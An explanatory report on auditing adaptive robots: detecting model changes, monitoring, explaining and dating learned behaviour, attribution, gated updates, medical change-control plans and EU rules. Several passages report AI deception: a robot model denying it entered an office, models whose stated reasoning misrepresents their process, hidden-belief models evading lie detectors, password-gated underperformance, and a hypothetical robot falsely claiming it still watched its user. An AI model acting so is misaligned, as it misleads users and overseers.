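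The researchers followed 189 online models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they could not confirm. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method works only where providers return log probabilities, as they did for 23% of the models the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter.

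Adapter training was much harder to detect than ordinary training. In one small model, a single training step with an adapter moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step. Adapters are an attractive way for home robots to store what they learn from their users, so a test that easily detects a provider's new model could miss this learning.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only a model's ordinary answers. The team looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so the model starts to give the same answer every time. The team monitored 53 online models for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the host, Together AI, had redirected requests to a different model. Hourly monitoring would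 cost an average of $0.52 per model a year.

Near-ties might also make good probes for robots. A manufacturer could include scenes in which its fall detector is almost undecided, because the detector's answers to these should change first when the weights shift. But a changed answer shows only that something has changed, so the manufacturer would still need the emergency probes to find out whether the robot had become less safe.

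*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test of this kind for relays, services that pass customers' requests on to a model. Providers also have reason to run such tests. According to the near-tie paper, infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model.

### Monitoring in practice

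Rao and colleagues examined how organisations monitor AI after release for NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The report concentrates on generative AI, but its six categories also fit robots:

| Category | What the monitor checks | Example for a care robot |
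|---|---|---|
| Functionality | whether the system still works as intended | it still comes at nine |
| Operational | whether the service stays available | it can still reach the telephone network |
| Human factors | how people and the system affect each other | its user still answers its questions |
| Security | attacks and misuse | nobody else can command it |
| Compliance | whether the system follows laws and rules | it keeps the records that the law requires |
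| Large-scale impacts | wider effects on people | residents with such robots still get visitors |

The report lists detecting drift as a barrier, its term for a known obstacle, and the lack of agreed baselines as a gap, an area that has had too little attention. Baselines are especially hard to set for an adaptive robot. If the manufacturer compares the robot's behaviour with its first week, everything useful it has learned looks like drift, but if the comparison is with last week, a slow decline may never look large enough to report. It would help to make both comparisons and to give safety functions fixed limits that learning cannot change.

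Fragmented logging is another barrier. When a system runs on several computers, delays between them make it impossible to record the state of every part at the same instant. The care robot, its home hub and a cloud model might each keep a complete log, but the logs could still show events in different orders. A monitor with access to only the robot's log could mistake a lost connection for a learned habit. The AgiBot robot that stacked two tablets could have caused the same confusion.

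Field results from home robots are still too small to support many conclusions. Sunday's trial of its Memo robot averaged 93 folded items per home. If the robot had begun to mishandle 2% of items instead of 1% in one home, the CUSUM would have needed about eight times as many items from that home to detect the change. The pooled total of 1,860 items was large enough to detect a doubling that affected all the homes early in the trial. Sunday's headline figure for work without remote control averages all the homes and weeks, so it can't show whether the robot got worse in any one of them.

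## Can the system explain why it now acts differently?

A monitor could warn the woman's daughter that the robot has stopped its evening check. If she asks why, she might mean one of three things: why the robot stayed on its dock last night, why it stays there now when a month ago it came every evening, or which experience taught it to stay. In the invented home, the answers are that the robot's score was below 0.2, that the score had fallen from 0.8, and that her mother had waved the robot away fourteen times. An investigator might find the low score in a log of one night, but needs an older copy of the learned state to discover the decline and a record of what the robot learned from to discover the dismissals.

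### Why did it do that?

Robots are easiest to question when their programs store explicit beliefs and goals. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a design by Harbers and colleagues that keeps past beliefs, goals and actions in a behaviour log. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals that explain it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), where BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, gives the example of a robot that mixes ingredients by hand and explains that it wants to make pancakes and has no mixer.

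*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) adapts a debugging method for programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals, so that ordinary users can question a robot. The program records a trace of events as it runs and uses it to answer why-questions. These answers deserve a good deal of trust, because the beliefs and goals in the trace are the ones that produced the action. A neural network has no explicit list of beliefs and goals from which to answer such questions.

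For other robots, researchers have used language models that read ordinary log files. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) traces the idea to 2023 work by González-Santamarta and colleagues. A later system, *ROS Help Desk* (2025), works with the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework used in an estimated 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024. These robots publish text messages in a common format, and a language model uses them to answer questions about what the robot is doing. The system's designers warn that log messages don't reliably capture every error, so an explanation built from the log will leave out any error that wasn't recorded.

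A log can also be too long for a language model to read at once. The care robot produces 11 megabytes of text records a day, or roughly 2.7 million tokens. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes systems that deal with this by retrieving only the relevant parts of the log. This works if the retrieval software can identify those parts. If someone asked about the evening of the fall, the software would probably retrieve that evening's records and leave out the dismissals from weeks before.

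Few studies of such tools measure whether an explanation is true. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model's narration of a robot's experience helped people recover from the robot's failures more efficiently. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) generated explanations from an agent's observed situations and actions alone, and its user study found them as helpful as a human expert's. But an explanation based only on these observations can't separate two causes that produce the same behaviour, such as when a robot stays on the dock because it has learned to skip the check or because its clock is broken.

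*Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) measured accuracy by putting 1,230 questions about three robot systems to nine language models and comparing the answers with known correct ones. The models could answer accurately, but some repeatedly misread how parts of a system communicate. The questions concerned the structure of the software, not what a robot had done, so the results provide little evidence about how well the models would read an accident log. Still, misreading how parts communicate would matter in a case like Rose's, where the lost connection between the robot and the home's hub was central.

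Letting the robot answer from its own flight recorder creates another problem. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, list answers to "Why did you just do that?" among the benefits of their recorder. They concede in a footnote that the robot's control system would then have to read the recorder, which breaks the rule that the recorder stays passive. An adaptive robot that could read its own log might learn from it, and an investigator would then have to count the recorder among the possible causes of the accident. One way round this is to copy the log to a separate device, such as the daughter's phone, and run the explanation software there, with nothing sent back to the robot.

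### Why now and not a month ago?

People also ask questions that a system cannot answer from a single night's log. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a collection of users' questions, includes "Do you ever mistakenly misplace things?" To answer that, or to explain any change in its behaviour, the system needs a record of what it did over time.

An engineer can track feature importance, a measure of how much a system's decisions depend on each input, by shuffling one input across many recorded situations and counting how many decisions change. Suppose that shuffling a person's position in the room changes 2% of a fall detector's decisions in January and 21% in April. The detector now relies more on where the person is lying, so it could have learned to ignore one corner. The figures don't show which corner, if any, it ignores, or whether the change was for the worse.

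Explanations that treat each feature separately can also be incomplete. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020) criticises an early method because it inspects drift in only one feature at a time. A survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), points out that one drifting feature is enough to detect a change, but explaining the change may require looking at how all the features interact. If the detector ignores the woman only when she lies on the carpet after lunch, separate figures for place and time won't reveal the combination. The survey also concludes that a drift explanation can't be formally defined, because the useful kind depends on the problem.

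Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift*, train a model to detect the drift and then apply existing explanation methods to that model. For a home robot, an engineer might train a classifier to tell March's sensor data from April's and find that it relies on the patch of floor where a new armchair stands. This explains how the home changed, but the robot may also have changed.

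*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) tries to distinguish a shift in the inputs from a change in which answer goes with them. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the system to decide otherwise. In January, the robot might have called for help if the woman had lain still for one minute longer, and in April only if she had lain still for ten. The method tracks these explanations over time for groups of similar cases. Combined with an analysis of the data and the model, it can tell the two kinds of change apart.

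An investigator who has two snapshots can compare them directly. DeltaXplainer, the method in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), produces rules that describe where two versions disagree. For the care robot, it could work like this:

1. Run the snapshot from the first night and the one from the morning of the fall on the same 1,000 recorded situations.
2. Mark every situation in which they choose different actions. Suppose there are 30.
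3. Train a decision tree to predict the marks from the features of each situation.
4. Read the branches. Here they might give "after nine in the evening, woman in bedroom".

The result is short and an auditor can test it, but it may miss rare differences. If the snapshots disagreed in only three of the 1,000 situations, a tree that always predicted agreement would be right 99.7% of the time. The DeltaXplainer experiments included models with only sparse differences, which the paper describes as hard to capture. The experiments also used tables of data, such as electricity records, which are much easier to turn into readable rules than camera images.

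Researchers are also training language models to describe what they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of one model, each trained to show a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then train one adapter that makes any copy describe its own behaviour, and test it on copies it was not trained on. Anthropic reports that the adapter also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways. In a follow-up, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers ask the model about the change that training made to its weights. A home robot's nightly adapter is such a change, so in principle an investigator could ask the robot's model what the adapter contains. But a robot's habits build up from a user's ambiguous responses, and nobody has a list of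 correct descriptions of those habits to train on.

### Which night did the change appear?

If the manufacturer has kept nightly snapshots, an investigator can date a change without any explanation from the robot. Suppose there are 180 snapshots, and the robot made its evening check at the start but skips it in the latest one. The investigator runs the middle snapshot on a recording of the woman in her bedroom at nine. If the robot visits her, the change came later, and if it doesn't, the change came that night or earlier, so either result rules out about half the nights.

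Here is the search if the robot first skips the check on night 131:

| Replay | Snapshot | Result | Nights still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | visits | 91–180 |
| 2 | 135 | skips | 91–135 |
| 3 | 113 | visits | 114–135 |
| 4 | 124 | visits | 125–135 |
| 5 | 130 | visits | 131–135 |
| 6 | 133 | skips | 131–133 |
| 7 | 132 | skips | 131–132 |
| 8 | 131 | skips | 131 |

Eight replays are always enough, because eight yes-or-no results can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, while seven can distinguish only 128. Running fewer replays matters when each one needs a simulator or a furnished test room. If a replay takes a minute on a computer, the investigator may as well run all 180 in three hours and see the whole history.

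A robot that chooses partly at random needs several replays per snapshot, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. Suppose the robot skips the check in 10% of replays of snapshots from before the change and in 90% of replays of later ones. With one replay per snapshot, the search has a 57% chance of going wrong. Replaying each snapshot five times and taking the majority result reduces that chance to about 7% and brings the total to 40 replays.

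The search also depends on the change lasting. In the invented home it didn't, because the score recovered after the fall. Suppose the robot skipped the check from night 60 to night 75 and the woman fell on night 70. The robot would make the check when run from either the first or the last snapshot, so comparing the two would suggest that nothing had changed. The investigator has to start with the snapshot from the accident and search in both directions. Once a replay confirms that the robot skips the check in that snapshot, finding the start of the episode takes at most seven more replays, and finding the end takes at most another seven.

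If the behaviour switched on and off several times, this search will find a night on which it switched on, but perhaps not the last one before the accident. Replaying the nights between that night and the accident would show whether it was the last. If there is no accident to give a date, the investigator has to sample the snapshots. Testing every sixteenth snapshot, 11 in all, is certain to catch an episode of 16 nights or longer, but finding a one-night episode could take 180 replays.

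The search can correctly date a change without identifying its cause. It finds the night on which the score fell below 0.2, so the last dismissal can look decisive even though the decline had begun two weeks earlier. Recording how strongly each snapshot favours staying on the dock, as well as what it chooses, helps make a gradual decline visible.

### Which experience taught the robot?

Training-data attribution means trying to trace a system's behaviour to particular training examples. The most direct test is to retrain the system without one example and see whether the behaviour disappears. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes this as the rigorous check, but notes that researchers also use indirect tests because retraining takes so much computation.

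If a home robot trains for an hour every night on 1,000 examples, repeating two weeks of learning takes 14 hours. Repeating it once for each of the 14,000 examples, leaving out a different one each time, would take about 22 years on one computer. An investigator who already suspects the dismissals can remove them all together and retrain once, in 14 hours. The method is therefore practical only for testing a cause that someone already suspects.

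Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for the influence of a training example z on the system's output for a case z′:

influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the error, and the two ∇L terms are gradients, like those that the tracing system FG-Trac compares. H describes how the slope of the average training error changes as the weights move. Without H, the formula works much like FG-Trac's. H is too big to compute exactly for a large model. Even for an adapter with 20 million weights, H would have 400 trillion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

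The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point of lowest error, which rarely happens with neural networks. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

Influence methods have given modest results in tests on language models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study they cite, an influence method was worse than a keyword search at finding texts that stated a fact. These failures are hard to interpret because a model might have learned the fact from some other text, in which case the method correctly ranked that text higher.

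Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this by training pairs of models. One model in each pair learned from a full collection of texts, and the other from the same collection without any sentence that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or stated a chosen fact. If only the first model got the test cases right, the removed sentences must have taught it. The researchers then checked whether three influence methods gave those sentences high scores. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The results also varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had learned.

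An investigator can therefore use influence scores to list experiences that may have caused the change, but the scores can't show that any of them did. The models studied were also small language models learning from up to 5.6 billion tokens, while a robot that learns from 1,000 examples a night leaves far fewer to search. A manufacturer could test how reliable a method is on its own robot before any accident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual test, which retrains a model on random parts of its data and checks whether the scores predict how each version behaves.

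Retraining without one example can fail to reveal its influence if other examples taught the same lesson. If the daughter and a carer both told the robot not to disturb the woman, deleting only one instruction would change nothing, and neither would appear responsible. Results can also vary by chance between training runs, so the investigator has to repeat the retraining both with and without the suspected examples.

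A more basic difficulty is that what a robot learns affects what it experiences next. Retraining the care robot without any one of the fourteen dismissals would leave its score at 0.203, just high enough to continue the visits, so each one would seem decisive. But without that dismissal, the robot in the home would have come again the next evening, been waved away and stopped visiting anyway. Retraining can't show this because it leaves all the other experiences unchanged.

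The choice of attribution method can also be abused. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a claim, even after other methods had failed to support it. After an accident, a manufacturer might prefer the method whose results put the blame on the user. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the methods before anyone sees the results and asking for the results from every method.

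### Can an explanation serve as evidence?

A robot that runs on a language model can give a fluent explanation that doesn't match what happened. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes robots that state a plan showing a good understanding of the task but move in ways that contradict it. A robot can also do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. Anthropic found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that even the reasoning a model writes out before answering does not always reflect how it reached the answer.

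*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. When the scenarios were written descriptions, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

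The researchers built the scenarios to expose failures, so 62% is not an estimate of how often a home robot would give a false account. The result does show that a capable model can deny what it did, which is reason enough not to accept a robot's account unchecked. Because the results differed in the written versions, a manufacturer cannot use a chatbot's good record in text conversations as proof that its robot gives honest explanations. A log of a physical robot's position would show whether it had entered the office.

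An auditor also cannot rely on software to catch false answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of four lie detectors for language models. When the researchers prompted models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, three of the detectors were much less accurate. The fourth, which reads the model's written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, partly because the researchers' method of selecting models favoured beliefs that were readable in the reasoning. The researchers concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

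An adaptive robot can also give a wrong answer without being dishonest. If the daughter asks it a month after the fall why it didn't come, it may have no trace of the old score and can only offer a plausible reason. An investigator who wants the robot's account should ask a copy restored from a snapshot taken on the evening of the fall, and keep the live robot from learning from the interview.

### What can an auditor use an explanation for?

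An explanation is most useful for deciding what to test. If the restored copy's explanation is that the woman prefers not to be disturbed, the auditor can look for the events behind that preference, raise the score in the copy to see whether the visits resume, and retrain without the dismissals. If the results all agree with the explanation, the tests support the finding without it. If the snapshot or the training record is missing, the auditor can report the explanation only as an untested possibility. An explanation from a trace of explicit beliefs and goals needs less checking, but someone still has to confirm that the trace is complete and that the beliefs were true.

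An explanation that the robot gave before the accident is evidence of what the woman had been told, even if it was wrong. Suppose she had asked why it no longer came in the evening, and it had falsely replied that it was still watching over her. That reply could explain why she left her alarm pendant in a drawer. The log should therefore keep the robot's explanations word for word, with the time and the software version that gave each one.

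## How can learning be limited so that the system stays auditable?

The manufacturer of the care robot could have made the investigation much easier by deciding, before it sold the robot, which parts of the robot could change with experience. The strictest choice is to switch learning off after sale. Every copy then runs a version that the manufacturer has tested, and the auditor has only one learned state to examine, unless the robot still writes to a memory or a user profile. But the robot also keeps any faults it had when it was sold and can't adjust to a new armchair.

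A designer can also let the robot learn only by adjusting a few numbers within fixed bounds. Suppose a factory robot may learn how long to pause between picks (16 possible values), how high to approach the bin (10) and where to hand over a part (12). A simulator that needs a minute per combination could test all 1,920 in 32 hours, before deployment. Testing every possible combination of weights in an adapter with 20 million of them would be impossible.

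Many useful skills don't fit into three numbers. For those, the manufacturer can let a neural network learn freely and put a non-learning safety function between the network and the motors.

### An arm that can't learn its own speed limit

Suppose a factory arm learns its path and timing from the crew around it. It may move at up to 1.5 metres per second when nobody is near. When a scanner detects a person within 1.5 metres, a separate controller caps the speed at 0.25 metres per second. Learning can't change the cap, the scanner's settings or the controller's software.

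The cap has to take effect before the person reaches the arm. Suppose the controller needs 0.1 seconds to react and the arm needs another 0.4 seconds to slow down evenly. In that half second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.15 metres before it starts to brake and 0.35 metres while braking. Together they close 1.3 metres of the 1.5-metre gap, leaving 0.2 metres.

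An auditor can check this calculation without knowing what the network has learned, but it holds only if the arm brakes in 0.4 seconds. If the arm learns a path on which it carries a heavy part at full stretch, braking might take 0.6 seconds. The person and the arm would then move about 1.8 metres closer together, so they could collide before the arm had slowed to the cap. The manufacturer therefore has to measure braking at the worst load and posture the arm could learn to use, or limit the load and posture too.

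The controller should log both the speed the network requested and the speed it was allowed. If the controller slowed 2% of movements in January and 20% in June, the network's behaviour has changed, even though the arm never broke the speed limit.

A speed cap also doesn't prevent some hazards. Even at low speed, a learned path could pass at face height or trap a hand against a fixture. Learned timing could bring the arm into the shared area 40 times an hour instead of 10. Each of these hazards needs its own limit, such as a zone that the arm may not enter.

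### Harm by omission

The care robot that stayed on its dock while its user lay on the floor would have satisfied every physical limit, because it was not moving and exerted no force on anyone.

To prevent this, the manufacturer needs to set a minimum for what the robot does. The simplest minimum would keep the score for the evening check from falling below 0.2, so that the robot never gave up its visits. But if the robot could still learn when to visit, and found the woman more welcoming at eight than at nine, it would have checked on her half an hour before she fell and then returned to its dock for the night.

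A better limit would set the longest time that may pass without a sign that she is well. If the limit were 12 hours, a fall just after one check could go unnoticed for almost 12 hours. A shorter limit would mean more interruptions. The manufacturer has to choose a number and defend it, and an auditor can compare the log with that number.

The robot should also count confirmations, such as an answer or a wave, and call someone if it gets none. If it counted visits instead, it could ask its question too quietly for her to hear, get no answer and still meet the requirement.

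### Holding updates back and undoing them

In a gated update, the robot trains a copy of its learned state and leaves the working version unchanged. The copy replaces the working version if it passes fixed tests, including probe tests of emergencies. If it fails, the robot keeps the old version and logs the failure. The auditor gets a list of approved versions with their test results, and has fewer versions to search if updates are monthly instead of nightly.

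The result depends on which version the gate compares each update with. Suppose the care robot's gate rejects any update that lowers the evening-check score by more than 0.1. The largest drop in one night is 0.08, so if the gate compares each update with the previous night's version, all fourteen pass and the visits stop. If the gate compares each update with the version the manufacturer sold, it rejects the second one, because the score would fall from the original 0.8 to 0.65.

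Rollback means restoring an earlier learned state after a bad update gets through. The manufacturer needs a snapshot of that state and a way to test the restored version. The robot should save its current state as evidence before restoring the earlier one.

Rollback also doesn't remove the cause of the change. If a technician restored the score to 0.8 while the woman still waved the robot away every evening, the robot would again stop visiting after two weeks.

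### Change-control plans for medical devices

Medical device regulators have developed gated updates furthest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally assesses a device at one point in time and generally asks manufacturers to apply again for significant changes. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress gave a legal basis in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises both, can make the planned changes without applying again.

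The current guidance for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was published that August and is not binding. Agency staff described the parts of a plan in a webinar on the previous version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change, whether software or a person will apply it, and whether every device or only some will receive it. A modification protocol then sets out, for each change, how the manufacturer will handle the data, retrain the model, test the result against pass criteria it has set in advance, and deliver the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

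In the invented home, a combined assessment might have shown that a robot that spoke more quietly and learned from unanswered questions could learn to stop asking a woman who hadn't heard it.

One FDA example, reported by MedTech Dive, is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under a plan, the manufacturer could retrain the monitor to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detected at least as many real emergencies. The manufacturer would have to apply again if it wanted the monitor to predict instability rather than detect it.

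IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) sets out similar principles for regulators in many countries, though it creates no legal requirements. A plan should include a mechanism that blocks any change that fails the pass criteria, and should describe how the manufacturer will record the failure. The document also allows for changes that differ between patients. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the EU's AI Act makes a comparable exception for changes the provider defined in advance.

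An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, shows how a plan works in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original. The developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

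### How many devices have a plan?

Most AI medical devices have no predetermined change control plan, but the share that do varies between counts. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counted 12 among 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, or 14.0%.

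These figures can't all describe the same set of devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 22 radiology AI devices with plans from 2025. Adding the 28 from 2024 gives 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Inconsistent public records may be part of the reason. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the FDA's database and the device's own summary differed, and the reviewers had to resolve the differences by hand.

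The public summaries also leave out much of what an auditor would want. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 72% of the plans in Dabek's study disclosed all four elements the team looked for. In the radiology review, the summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and gave no level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans, which the FDA sees, may contain both.

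None of this shows that a plan has yet covered a device that keeps learning from one patient. The FDA's guidance applies to devices that update themselves automatically, and the agency suggests setting guardrails for them. But in November 2024, the FDA's Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to MedTech Dive. The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, wider compatibility and improvements to the algorithm, which a manufacturer can carry out and test centrally.

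### An insulin pump that adapts to its wearer

Some regulated devices adapt to one person, though in a much simpler way. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that the FDA approved in 2016, reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the wearer's background insulin every five minutes, aiming for a fixed glucose level of 120 milligrams per decilitre. Every day it also recalculates some of its settings, including the maximum background insulin it may give, from the wearer's insulin use over the previous two to six days.

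The pump presumably doesn't count as adaptive AI in Paulsen's sense, because its formula stays the same and only a few numbers in it change. But one of those numbers is a safety limit, so the limit depends on the wearer's history. The pump records glucose readings, doses and alarms, which a clinician can upload and review. To judge whether a dose exceeded the safety limit, an auditor would also need to know what the limit was that day.

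The pump's designers also limited how long it may hold back before a person has to check, a limit the care robot lacked. If the pump has given the minimum amount of insulin for two and a half hours, or the maximum for four, it alerts the wearer to take a finger-prick measurement, because either extreme could mean that the sensor is wrong.

### Bio-creep

A device can get worse over a series of updates even if each update passes its test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses disease.

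Updates were judged on sensitivity, the share of ill people that the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people that it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

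The researchers compared six approval rules, running each simulation 50 times. They counted an approval as bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The table gives the highest average number of bad approvals within a window of 15 rounds, and the sensitivity at the end. In the second simulation, the proposals first improved, then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

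| Rule | What a new version must be acceptable against | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | nothing | – | no better than guessing | 15.00 | 71.1% |
| Reset | the latest version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | the original | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
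| BAC | every approved version | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | every approved version | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |
| Fixed | no updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |

Reset failed in the steady-decline simulation because it did not keep comparing new versions with the original. Baseline failed in the other simulation because, after the software had improved, a much worse version could still pass by matching the original. Change-control plans could fail in the same ways. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device, which guards against a steady decline but not against losing later improvements. Fibresolve's subgroup test compares each version with the previous one, so performance for a small group of patients could gradually decline over many updates.

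BAC and BABR also limit the errors that build up when a manufacturer tests many updates. If each test has a 5% risk of approving a bad update, 15 bad proposals would produce 0.75 bad approvals on average. BAC caps this average at 0.2 within the window, so each of 15 proposals would be allowed a risk of about 1.3%. BABR is similar but allows more risk after the software has clearly improved.

These rules need more data than one home can easily supply. In the simulation with ups and downs, each round added 200 new observations. A home robot with ten interactions a day would need 20 days to collect that many, and more than six months if only the evening check counted.

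Automatic rules for approving updates can also fail when conditions change. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. Software updated under BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantee holds only if the source of the data doesn't change. An elderly person's health and habits are unlikely to stay that constant. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

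### Reward Reports

A gate tests whether an update meets its target, but the target itself may be wrong. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed Reward Reports to address this problem in systems that learn from feedback. Each report describes what the designers want the system to achieve, what feedback it actually learns from and what risks come from the difference. Reward Reports build on model cards and datasheets, which document trained models and their data.

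In the care robot's report, the designers would have had to write that a wave counts against a visit because they took it as a sign that the visit was unwelcome. A reviewer might then have asked what happens if a healthy woman waves every evening. The designers would update the report as they learned how the robot behaved in real homes, so an auditor could see when they knew about a problem. The auditor would still need the log from each home, because the report covers the design and not what one user taught her robot.

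There is little evidence that anyone uses reward reports in practice. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a worked example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, but the researchers who proposed the reports wrote it. The example shows that outsiders can fill in such a report, but it doesn't show that a manufacturer would keep one up to date or that the report would prevent an accident.

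### Do limits defeat the purpose of personalisation?

A robot that must wait three weeks for permission to learn may seem pointless, since people buy adaptive robots for their ability to adapt. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* makes a similar complaint about medical software. It argues that rules written for slowly changing devices create minor problems for models their makers retrain occasionally, but major ones for models that learn in real time or close to it.

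The simulations by Feng and colleagues support part of this objection. In a simulation where software could be retrained on a growing set of patient data, sensitivity stayed at 57.4% if the software never changed, but reached 95.2% with BAC and 95.8% if every change was approved. BAC took longer to get there, so its sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole period, compared with 92.2% for approving every change. The gate therefore mostly delayed the improvement, and a frail user may not have years to wait for it.

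A manufacturer can avoid most of that delay by gating only the changes that affect a safety function. The robot could still learn immediately where the towels go, how loudly to speak and which route to take through the flat. Participants in the screwdriver study liked a robot that adapted behind a fixed safety shield, so people can value personalisation even within limits.

The conflict is harder when the user dislikes the safety function itself. The woman may not want a robot at her bedroom door every evening, and she has a right to refuse. The limit should then restrict what the robot may infer while leaving her free to decide. After a few dismissals, the robot could ask whether she wants the checks to stop, tell her that nothing else would detect a fall, and log her answer with the date. If she is too confused to choose, someone else has to make the choice, and the log should show who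 did.

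## What do laws and standards require today?

The EU will soon require some of the limits and logs that manufacturers can choose to build in. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex III lists the health and safety requirements that machines must meet before a company sells them in the EU.

### What must a machine record?

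Annex III requires every machine's control system to support a tracing log of interventions and of each safety software version uploaded after sale. The log must stay available for five years after the upload.

The annex also requires a decision record for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the machine must be able to record data on the software's safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for one year after collection.

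Under these provisions, only a competent national authority has a right to request the data, and it must give reasons. The data may be used only to show that the machine meets Annex III.

After a manufacturer's update, the tracing log would show which software the robot received and when. It probably wouldn't show what the robot learned by itself, because the robot computes that state on its own dock and nobody uploads it. A separate rule in Annex III might fill this gap, since it requires a machine to collect evidence of any change to its installed software or configuration, legitimate or not. The text leaves unclear whether new weights or a lower score count as such a change, and it sets no retention period for this evidence.

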